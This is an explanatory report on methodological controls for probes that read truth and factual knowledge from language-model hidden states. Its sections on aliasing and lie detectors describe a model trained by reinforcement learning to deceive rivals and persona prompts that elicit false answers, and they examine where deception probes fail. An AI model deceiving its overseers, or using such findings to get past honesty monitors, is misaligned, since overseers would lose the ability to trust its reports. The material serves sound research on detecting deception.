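# Controls for probe-based detection of factual knowledge in language models

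## What a probe measures and what it can be taken to show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal activity. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A person can't tell whether a sentence is true by looking at these numbers. A probe is a small statistical model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher fits to predict such a property from hidden states while the language model stays fixed.

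Researchers use probes because a model's answers are an unreliable guide to what it has learned, but a probe's score can also mislead. A high score may reflect the model's knowledge of a fact. It may instead arise because the probe learned the labels by itself, because the wording of the test items reveals the answer, or by chance.

### Making a truth probe

The running example in this report is a probe for statements such as "Lyon is in France". The researcher lists several hundred cities and writes two statements about each, a true one that names the city's own country and a false one that names another country. The researcher then runs the model on every statement and saves one hidden state from each run, always from the same layer and the same position in the sentence. The researcher fits the probe on some of these hidden states and their labels (1 for true, 0 for false) and scores it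 on the rest.

A probe's results depend on which token's hidden state it reads. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the hidden state at the full stop rather than at the last word, where the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether or not they were true.

The choice of layer can also inflate a probe's score. Someone who tries 32 layers on the test items and reports the best one may have picked a layer that scored well by chance. *LUMOS* (2026) picks the layer on a separate development set. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a permutation null that accounts for the choice of layer. Such a null is built by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the search for the best layer each time, which shows how high the best layer scores by chance.

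Held-out items must also be unrelated to the training items. If "Lyon is in France" is in the training set and "Lyon is in Peru" is in the test set, the probe has already been trained on a statement about Lyon. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, because hidden states from one chain of written reasoning closely resemble each other. It divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe fitted on the other four. In the Lyon example, the split should be by city, so that all statements about Lyon are in the same set.

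### The formulas

Logistic regression is the most common choice of probe. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p(h_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

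where $y_i$ is the label of item $i$. The sum punishes confident mistakes. The last term punishes large weights, which matters when there are thousands of weights and only hundreds of statements.

The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the hidden states of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

$$d=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad s(h)=d\cdot h$$

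The projection score $s(h)$ is the dot product of a hidden state $h$ with the direction. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a true average of (3, 1) and a false average of (1, 2). The direction is the true average minus the false average, (2, −1). A new state (2, 1) scores 2×2 − 1×1 = 3. The true average scores 5 and the false average 0, so the new state falls just on the true side of the midpoint, 2.5.

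These two probes can point in different directions even on clean data. If hidden states also vary with how famous the city is, along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the effect of fame. This helps it classify these statements, but its weights no longer point along the truth direction. The difference of means still does, provided that true and false statements have equally famous cities on average. Marks and Tegmark, who call this second method mass-mean probing, add the tilt only for test items from the same distribution as the training items, by scoring them with $d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class.

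To judge either probe, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. Five invented scores are enough to compute it:

| Statement | Label | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | true | 2.1 |
| Osaka is in Japan | true | 1.4 |
| Cusco is in Peru | true | 0.3 |
| Lyon is in Peru | false | 0.9 |
| Osaka is in France | false | −1.2 |

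Three true and two false statements make six pairs. The true statement scores higher in every pair except one, where the statement about Cusco scores 0.3 and "Lyon is in Peru" scores 0.9. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of zero, this probe classifies four of the five statements correctly. Adding 2 to every score makes it classify them all as true, which lowers accuracy to three in five but leaves the AUROC at 0.83.

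### Truth, correctness and fact probes

The Lyon probe is a truth probe, which detects whether a given statement is true. The researcher writes the statement, so the main risk comes from its wording.

A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Because this label depends on the model's performance, a probe can rely on anything that makes a question hard, and its accuracy can be mistaken for evidence of self-knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how combining easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events makes "correct" nearly the same label as "before the cutoff". A probe can then score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure questions from before the cutoff, which the model gets wrong even though the facts were probably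 in its training data.

Prompt length alone can partly predict the outcome a probe is trained to detect, and question difficulty can be a larger confound. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reported that a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is the same for both.

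A fact probe recovers the content of a fact, such as which country Lyon is in. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) predicts the value of one attribute from the hidden state at the entity's token, with one class per possible value. For "Lyon is in France", the probe reads the hidden state at "Lyon", before the country has appeared. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) does this for landmarks and their countries, and finds that the last token of the name works better than an average over the whole name. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) decoded attributes this way in all five models it tried, though only for facts whose answer was already among the model's top three predictions.

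In a fact probe, the name itself may reveal the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark's well-known probes recovered the map coordinates of places from the hidden states of Llama-2 models. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well the spelling of the names alone predicts those coordinates. For places around the world, spelling accounted for 61% of the variation in coordinates, and the probes still did clearly better. For places within New York City, spelling accounted for 33%, compared with 22% and 36% for the published probes, so the probes give no good evidence of a street-level map in the models.

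### Where truth probes came from

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs some internal notion of truth to continue a text well, because a correction is more likely to follow a false sentence. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly from tables, by pairing an item with its correct value ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") or with a value from another row. Their probe was a small neural network, which they tested on each topic after training it on the other five. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. The same probe using sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, got 54%.

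Those two headline figures are the best of five layers, and the worst layers gave 64% and 71%. Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the labels and found that accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%. They took this as evidence that the classifier could not simply memorise. The drop partly supports that reading, but 62.5% on meaningless labels is still well above chance. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, the last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy was only 62% because it labelled too many sentences true. Raising the cutoff brought accuracy to 71%.

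Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark studied the problem with simpler material, using short, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", each with a negated version. Their main concern was that a probe might detect probable text instead of truth, since a model assigns a higher probability to "Lyon is in France" than to "Lyon is in Peru". In their city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in". Probes that they trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than guessing on some datasets where truth and likelihood differ. By contrast, in the larger models, truth probes trained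 on statements comparing numbers correctly classified over 95% of Spanish–English translation statements.

That transfer result has held up better than scores within one dataset. Garg trained classifiers only on short strings of letters and words from the same statements. These classifiers scored 97% to 99% on the number comparisons, so a probe's success there shows very little. When trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the text classifier scored 49%, about chance, while the published probes scored 97%.

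Researchers still disagree about how general such directions are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which truth directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, and other work in which a probe trained on more than 40 datasets transfers well. It proposes that general and domain-specific directions coexist.

### Four claims of rising strength

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that told true statements from false with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is already determining truth in its early to middle steps. That is a long way to go on one number. At least four different claims are in play, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

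1. A probe can decode the label from the hidden states.
2. It can do so because of what the language model learned in training.
3. What it decodes is the fact, and not something that merely accompanies the fact in these items.
4. The language model uses that information to produce its output.

A held-out score measures only decodability. Garg notes that a hidden state cannot contain more information about a target than the input it came from. For example, anyone with an atlas can label "Lyon is in France" as true from the words alone. The model can only contribute by putting the answer in a form that a simple probe can pick up, which is a reason to keep the probe simple. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their interpretability survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a low score does not show that the information is missing, because the probe may be too weak to extract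 it.

To attribute a probe's accuracy to what the model learned, researchers must show that the same probe does worse on the text alone or on an untrained network.

Determining whether the probe has found the fact itself is harder. For the Lyon probe, the obvious test is "Lyon is not in France". Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe, trained on plain city statements, got 75% of the negated ones right in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 37%, worse than guessing, in the 70-billion-parameter one. A probe trained on "x is larger than y" statements scored 7% on "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model. That is about what one would expect if it were checking whether the first number was larger, rather than whether the statement was true. Training on both kinds of statement together helped.

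Some properties that correlate with truth are harder to control for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on items where the true answer is also the one the model is instructed to give, so the probe may track either. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which still uses their procedure, warns that its probes may track coherence or likelihood.

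A probe can also find information that does not determine the model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them, while a probe on its hidden states got 89.8% right.

Philosophers also distinguish between carrying information about something and representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, lists four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A probe score is evidence about the first condition. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink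 at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate, and the map does not represent the ink.

The table pairs the rival explanations of a high score with the controls that test them. The last column gives the number of the claim that each explanation affects.

| Rival explanation | Control | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, from few test items or a search over many layers | Confidence intervals; a separate set for choosing the layer; shuffled labels with the search repeated | 1 |
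| Test items share a city or question with training items | Split by city or question | 1 |
| The probe learned the labels by itself | The same probe on random labels, which gives its selectivity (real score minus random-label score) | 2 |
| Wording, length or format gives the label away | A classifier that sees only those surface cues | 2 |
| Any network of this shape would do as well | The same probe on a model with random weights | 2 |
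| The probe tracks how likely the text is | Negated statements; a probe trained on likely and unlikely text | 3 |
| The probe tracks another companion of the label, such as the prescribed answer or an easy question | Items on which the two disagree | 3 |
| The probe responds to anything in the right format | Inputs with no relevant content; statements about invented places | 3 |
| The information is present but idle | Interventions that change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output | 4 |

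## Building statements whose labels only the fact can predict

The control that takes the least work is to build, before training any probe, a dataset in which only the fact predicts the label. For any other property of the text, such as its length, its topic or the presence of "not", half of the statements that share a value of that property should be true and half false. A probe that detects only that property then scores no better than guessing.

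Careless sampling of false statements can let a probe score well from the country alone, without using the city. Suppose a list of 500 cities in 100 countries includes 40 French cities and one Maltese city, and the researcher draws each false country at random from the 100. "France" then appears in 40 true statements and about five false ones, while "Malta" appears in one true statement and about five false ones. Shuffling the column of correct countries among the cities, and swapping again wherever a city gets its own country back, makes every country appear as often in false statements as in true ones. With two cities, this gives "Lyon is in France", "Cusco is in Peru", "Lyon is in Peru" and "Cusco is in France". The shuffle also balances length between true and false statements, because both classes contain the same words.

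It can't balance likelihood, because the true statements are still more likely to appear in text than the false ones. Negated statements such as "Lyon is not in France" help because they keep the familiar pair of words but reverse the label.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed how badly probes can do when their training data contains no negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-30b and negated some of the statements about companies and scientific facts. Probes trained on the other topics classified 81% to 83% of the original scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. Adding 550 negated company statements and the original scientific facts to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. That is still poor,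 but the test was harsh, because a probe that had memorized "The earth orbits the sun" as true would get its negation wrong.

The two philosophers concluded that the probes had detected a property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". They doubt that better data can remove every such property. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, and those sentences also tend to be easy to verify and widely believed.

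Dispensing with labels does not avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, fits a probe $p$ to pairs consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ by minimising

$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term of the loss makes the probe's two outputs sum to one, and the second pushes them apart. A probe can satisfy both conditions by detecting truth, but also by detecting whether a sentence contains "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, their last-layer probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%. They had normalised the two groups separately to hide the grammatical difference, but this did not help.

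Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail, and repaired them by adding negated statements to the training data. They approximated each hidden state as

$$a\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains "not".

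In affirmative data $p$ is always +1, so the two directions appear only as a sum, and a difference-of-means probe finds $2(t_G+t_P)$. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones exceeds that of the false ones by

$$2(t_G+t_P)\cdot 2(t_G-t_P)=4\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if the general direction $t_G$ is longer than the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, and reverses their labels if it is shorter. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the $t_P$ terms cancel and the probe finds $2t_G$.

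To test the repair, Bürger and colleagues held out one topic at a time, along with its negated version. Their method averaged 93.9% accuracy on the held-out topic. Plain logistic regression trained on the same data averaged 94.5%, so the result owes more to the data than to the method. Neither method had been trained on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on these their accuracy fell to 75% and 70%, respectively.

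Statements need the same balance across topics. After removing both directions from the hidden states, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true city statements from false ones, which suggests that some features accompany truth within a single topic. They therefore drew equal numbers of statements from every topic, so that features specific to one topic would not dominate the direction.

Later work has narrowed their account. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, which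 Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated in later layers. The formula predicts this pattern, but the results show that the two directions are about equally strong only partway through the network.

Whether probes generalize to negation also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the test on six topics. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on all six in Llama-2-7B and passed on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they attribute to the larger model's greater capability. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, which is lenient. Probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models passed on four topics, but these probes read layers 12 and 13, close to the crossover that Poulis and colleagues found, so the choice of layer may explain some of those failures. Either way, researchers can't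 assume that a probe trained on affirmative statements will work on negated ones.

### A four-class design for the model's own answers

Shuffling countries works for a truth probe because the researcher writes the statements. For a correctness probe the model writes the answers, and right answers may be shorter than wrong ones or phrased differently. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, get round this by adding a word. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and marked each answer right or wrong by approximate string matching. They then appended "True" or "False" to the answer and trained the probe to predict whether the appended word was accurate. The probe reads the hidden state at that word. For the question "Which country is Lyon in?", the four classes look like this:

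| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| France (right) | True | 1 |
| France (right) | False | 0 |
| Peru (wrong) | True | 0 |
| Peru (wrong) | False | 1 |

The answer alone does not predict the label, because each answer appears once with label 1 and once with label 0. Neither does anything else that depends only on the question and the answer, such as length, style or difficulty. The appended word alone does not predict the label either, as long as half the answers are right. If 70% of them were right, a probe could score 70% using only the appended word, so Bhandari and colleagues made the four classes equal in size for training.

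They compared these probes with ordinary binary probes, which read the answer's last token and predict directly whether the answer is right. Both kinds were small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. HaluEval and PopQA are two other question sets, and PopQA focuses on little-known people and things.

| Model | Test questions | Four-class AUROC | Binary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
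| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

On two of the three models, the binary probe does better on TriviaQA and worse on the other sets, as one would expect if it had picked up cues specific to TriviaQA. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. A binary probe fitted at the appended word would separate the two effects, but this control is missing. The test sets also differed for Gemma on HaluEval, where the four-class probe had 1,712 examples, two for each answer, and the binary probe had 2,572, one for each answer.

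PopQA also has a problem with its labels. Llama asked for clarification in 22% of its PopQA samples, and the string matching counted each request as a wrong answer. A probe that detected requests for clarification would get credit for detecting errors.

A surface cue can still predict the label in this design if it is combined with the appended word. Suppose short answers are usually right. Then "short answer followed by True" usually has label 1, and "short answer followed by False" usually has label 0, even though length alone doesn't predict the label. A linear probe can't form this combination from separate signals for length and for the word, since both signals have the same average in the two classes. A neural-network probe can, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may do so. Their best linear probe for Gemma still reached 0.711 on TriviaQA, so the language model's hidden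 states must already combine the word with something about the answer, either its correctness or a surface cue.

### When truth and the instructed answer coincide

A dataset can be balanced for length, topic and negation and still fail to separate truth from obedience. Most probe data comes from settings where the model is supposed to be truthful, so the true answer is also the expected one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls complete agreement between two such labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival.

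On ally trials, the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are the same list of zeros and ones, so fitting a probe to either gives the same probe. On rival trials every prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. Swapping the labels turns every pair that the probe ranks correctly into one that it ranks incorrectly. For a probe fitted on ally trials, then, the two AUROCs on rival trials must sum to one:

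$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that reinforcement learning had trained to deceive rivals, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 on rival trials as a detector of the truth and 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with truth labels, scored 1.000. The truth was therefore still decodable, and the 0.006 alone does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels does not account for all of the gain. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may simply be reading a retained copy of it.

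Aliasing doesn't determine which of the aliased variables a probe tracks. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the truth. Further testing on ally trials wouldn't show which variable a probe tracks. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, yet on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

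The remedy for the Lyon probe is to run some statements under an instruction to answer falsely but still label them by the facts. Each instruction should cover true and false statements equally. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction, so even a neutral instruction can reveal the label if it accompanies only one class.

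### Eight probes and fifteen personas

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked whether published probes had this weakness. They asked three models factual questions under a normal assistant prompt and again under one of 15 personas that reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as true if it matched what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions on which the assistant was right.

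Most of the eight probes seemed to perform well at first, but the false answers all came from persona prompts, so the system prompt alone predicted every label. The researchers then put both the true and false answers under the same persona prompt. Three further tests each separate truth from one property that usually accompanies it. The likelihood test uses worked examples with a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one. The persona-belief test gives a character a false private belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13. The compliance test asks for an answer in square brackets and offers "(13)" and "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6, so that only the wrong answer follows the instruction. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and the researchers' own.

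| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
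| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, negations and instructed falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two probes that fell below chance under the shared prompt were both trained on data in which an instruction to be honest or deceptive revealed the label. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts hardly changed. On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below chance except one, and that one ranked answers the wrong way round on the original prompts and on persona belief. The first row's probe was trained on data balanced for negation, following Marks and Tegmark and Bürger and colleagues, but this did nothing to separate truth from compliance.

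The last row shows the results of the repair, in which von Klinski and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training data. The system prompt for these questions tells the model to give the wrong answer, and each question appears with both answers, labelled by the facts. The perfect scores on compliance and likelihood are unsurprising, because the new examples target those two companions. The 0.976 under persona prompts is better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. The list of companions may still be incomplete, because on another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three separate tests but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

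### Shortcuts from mixed tasks and telling names

Pooling different kinds of material in a benchmark can create shortcuts. RAGTruth collects answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with human labels for hallucinations, meaning content the documents don't support. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the third task, compared with 52% and 46% on the other two. They wrote a rule that labels every answer on the third task as hallucinated and every other answer as not hallucinated, which had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal states, scored 0.733 and 0.746 in its two versions.

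The first version of ReDeEP scored only 0.395, 0.577 and 0.636 within single tasks. Its overall score was higher than any of these because pooling the tasks raises a detector's score if it can tell them apart. The tasks are easy to tell apart because only the third has prompts containing JSON, a format for structured data. A logistic regression on the model's hidden states recognised the task perfectly, so the cue is available to a probe, but this doesn't prove that the published detectors rely on it. A researcher can remove the cue by sampling so that every task has the same share of hallucinations, or expose it by reporting each task separately.

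Names cause a different problem when the language model itself relies on them as a shortcut. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on some of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. When $\rho$ was zero, some detectors, including linear probes, could tell the models' hallucinations from their correct answers. All of these detectors got much worse as $\rho$ rose towards 0.9. A model that has learned the pattern uses the surname to guess, with confidence, the birth city of someone outside its training data, and the internal signs of a guess disappear.

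The effect also appears outside invented data. Wang and colleagues grouped questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by how often the things named in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia article. In the group where they appear together most often, most detectors did barely better than chance at spotting the errors of two open models.

Balancing the probe's labels can't remove associations the language model has learned, such as the one between French-sounding names and France. But researchers can include items with misleading names and score them separately. For example, Baton Rouge sounds French but is in Louisiana, so a probe that classifies "Baton Rouge is in France" as true is relying on the name.

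### Splitting by entity, relation and template

A balanced dataset can still leak through the split between training and test items. These rules cover the usual leaks:

1. Assign each entity to training or test before writing any statements, so that its negations, its rewordings and the answers a model gives about it all stay on one side. Levinstein and Herrmann got about 97% on statements about capitals, and attribute part of that to heavy overlap with the city statements in training. If the countries must be new as well, divide the countries first and take true and false ones from the same side.
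2. Limit how much any one question can count. Bhandari and colleagues keep at most one right and one wrong answer per test question.
3. Hold out a whole relation, such as the home countries of inventors, together with its negated version. A probe that passes has found more than a feature of city statements.
4. Hold out at least one template and one instruction. The ally–rival game split its trials at random, so the same prompt wordings could occur on both sides, and its perfect scores don't show that the probes would survive a new wording.
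5. Check the balance again after splitting, on each side separately. Check pairs of properties too, since length and an appended word can predict together what neither predicts alone.
6. Tune on one dataset and test on another, as Dubanowska and colleagues recommend even for detectors that need no labels, because their settings also fit the data they were tuned on.
7. Report scores for each template and topic as well as the pooled score. Bürger and colleagues found that projections onto the truth direction shrink as statements get longer and that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cutoffs, so pooling can also make a sound probe look worse.

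A new relation usually brings new entities and new wording, so a probe's failure on it could come from any of these changes. Holding out only the cities in one test and only a wording in another narrows down the cause.

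## Baselines that lack the model's learned knowledge

Researchers can balance a dataset only against the cues they think of. To measure what the remaining cues are worth, they train a second classifier on the same items, labels and split as the probe, but without the trained model's hidden states. The probe could have reached this baseline's score without anything the model learned, so only the excess counts as evidence about the model:

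$$\text{added}=\text{score}_{\text{probe}}-\max_b\,\text{score}_b$$

where $b$ runs over the baselines. Suppose the Lyon probe scores 95% and the best baseline 88%. The hidden states then add seven points, rather than the 45 that separate the probe from guessing.

### Majority class, length and format

The weakest baseline gives every item the most common label. It scores 50% on a balanced set of statements, but correctness labels are rarely balanced. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly, a classifier that always predicts "wrong" is 70% accurate. Its AUROC is still 0.5, because it gives every item the same score. A slightly stronger baseline predicts the label from a few counts, such as the number of words, digits and capital letters in the question.

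*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* proposes counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier that reads the question text. The study fits four such classifiers and uses the strongest. One is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word or word pair a weight and sums the weights. Another uses counts like those above, a third adds the question's subject area, and the fourth adds a human's label for how hard the question should be. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-1.7B, with the probe reading the last token of the prompt before the model answers.

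| What the probe predicts | Majority class | Strongest text baseline | Probe | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer will be right (all questions) | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| The answer will be right (events before the training cutoff) | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| The answer will be right (obscure events before the cutoff) | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| The question concerns events after the cutoff | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | +3.0 |
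| The model will refuse rather than answer wrongly | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

In the second row, the probe beats the majority class by 32 points, but the text baseline beats it by 29. For correctness, the probe's margins over the text baseline are all within the variation between test folds. The refusal margin is about four times that variation and the cutoff margin about six times, although the year named in a question is almost enough to determine the cutoff label. A margin of two points can arise without any signal, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers.

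The same procedure gave a different result for Llama 3.2 3B. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its correctness probe beat the strongest text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama often refuses to answer, and the labels counted refusals as wrong, so the probe might have been detecting refusals. With refusals removed, the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. A tie between a probe and a text baseline in one small model is therefore weak evidence about other models.

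### Bag of words

A bag-of-words classifier can also reveal flaws in the dataset. In the shuffled city statements, every city and country appears equally often in true and false statements, so no sum of word weights can predict the label. If the classifier scores well above 50%, the statements aren't properly balanced. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a bag-of-words classifier to clean the training data for a probe meant to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They removed samples that the classifier could sort mostly by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

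The baseline is also useful when researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. In Garg's transfer tests on translations, the text classifiers scored about 50%, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 96% or more, so the hidden states contributed something. When trained on plain city statements and tested on negated ones, the text classifier scored 35%, close to the 37% scored by the 70-billion-parameter model's probe.

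After training on "larger than" statements, the text classifier scored exactly 0% on "smaller than" statements, because every cue it had learned now predicted the wrong label. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 7%, which was better than the text baseline but far worse than chance. A probe therefore has to beat the majority class as well as the text baseline.

### Sentence embeddings and other language models

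A bag of words ignores word order and treats "film" and "movie" as unrelated. A stronger text baseline fits a classifier to sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network computes to summarise a sentence's meaning. Azaria and Mitchell's BERT baseline was of this kind and scored 54%.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with three text baselines: a bag of words, a classifier that also used fragments of words, and embeddings from the E5 encoder. The probes predicted whether a request to an AI agent needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything, as a booking does. On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The baselines did so 83.3% to 86.0% of the time, so most of the probes' success could be matched using the text,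 and the rest might have come from subtler cues.

To separate the two, Choo and colleagues made 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label on one of the three questions. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On the label that the wording targeted, the Llama 3.1 8B probe was right 79.1% of the time and the text baselines 61.8% to 62.3%. When all three labels had to be correct, the probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 percentage points on ordinary requests to 22 on misleading ones. The probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, however, so it had relied on some of the same cues as the baselines.

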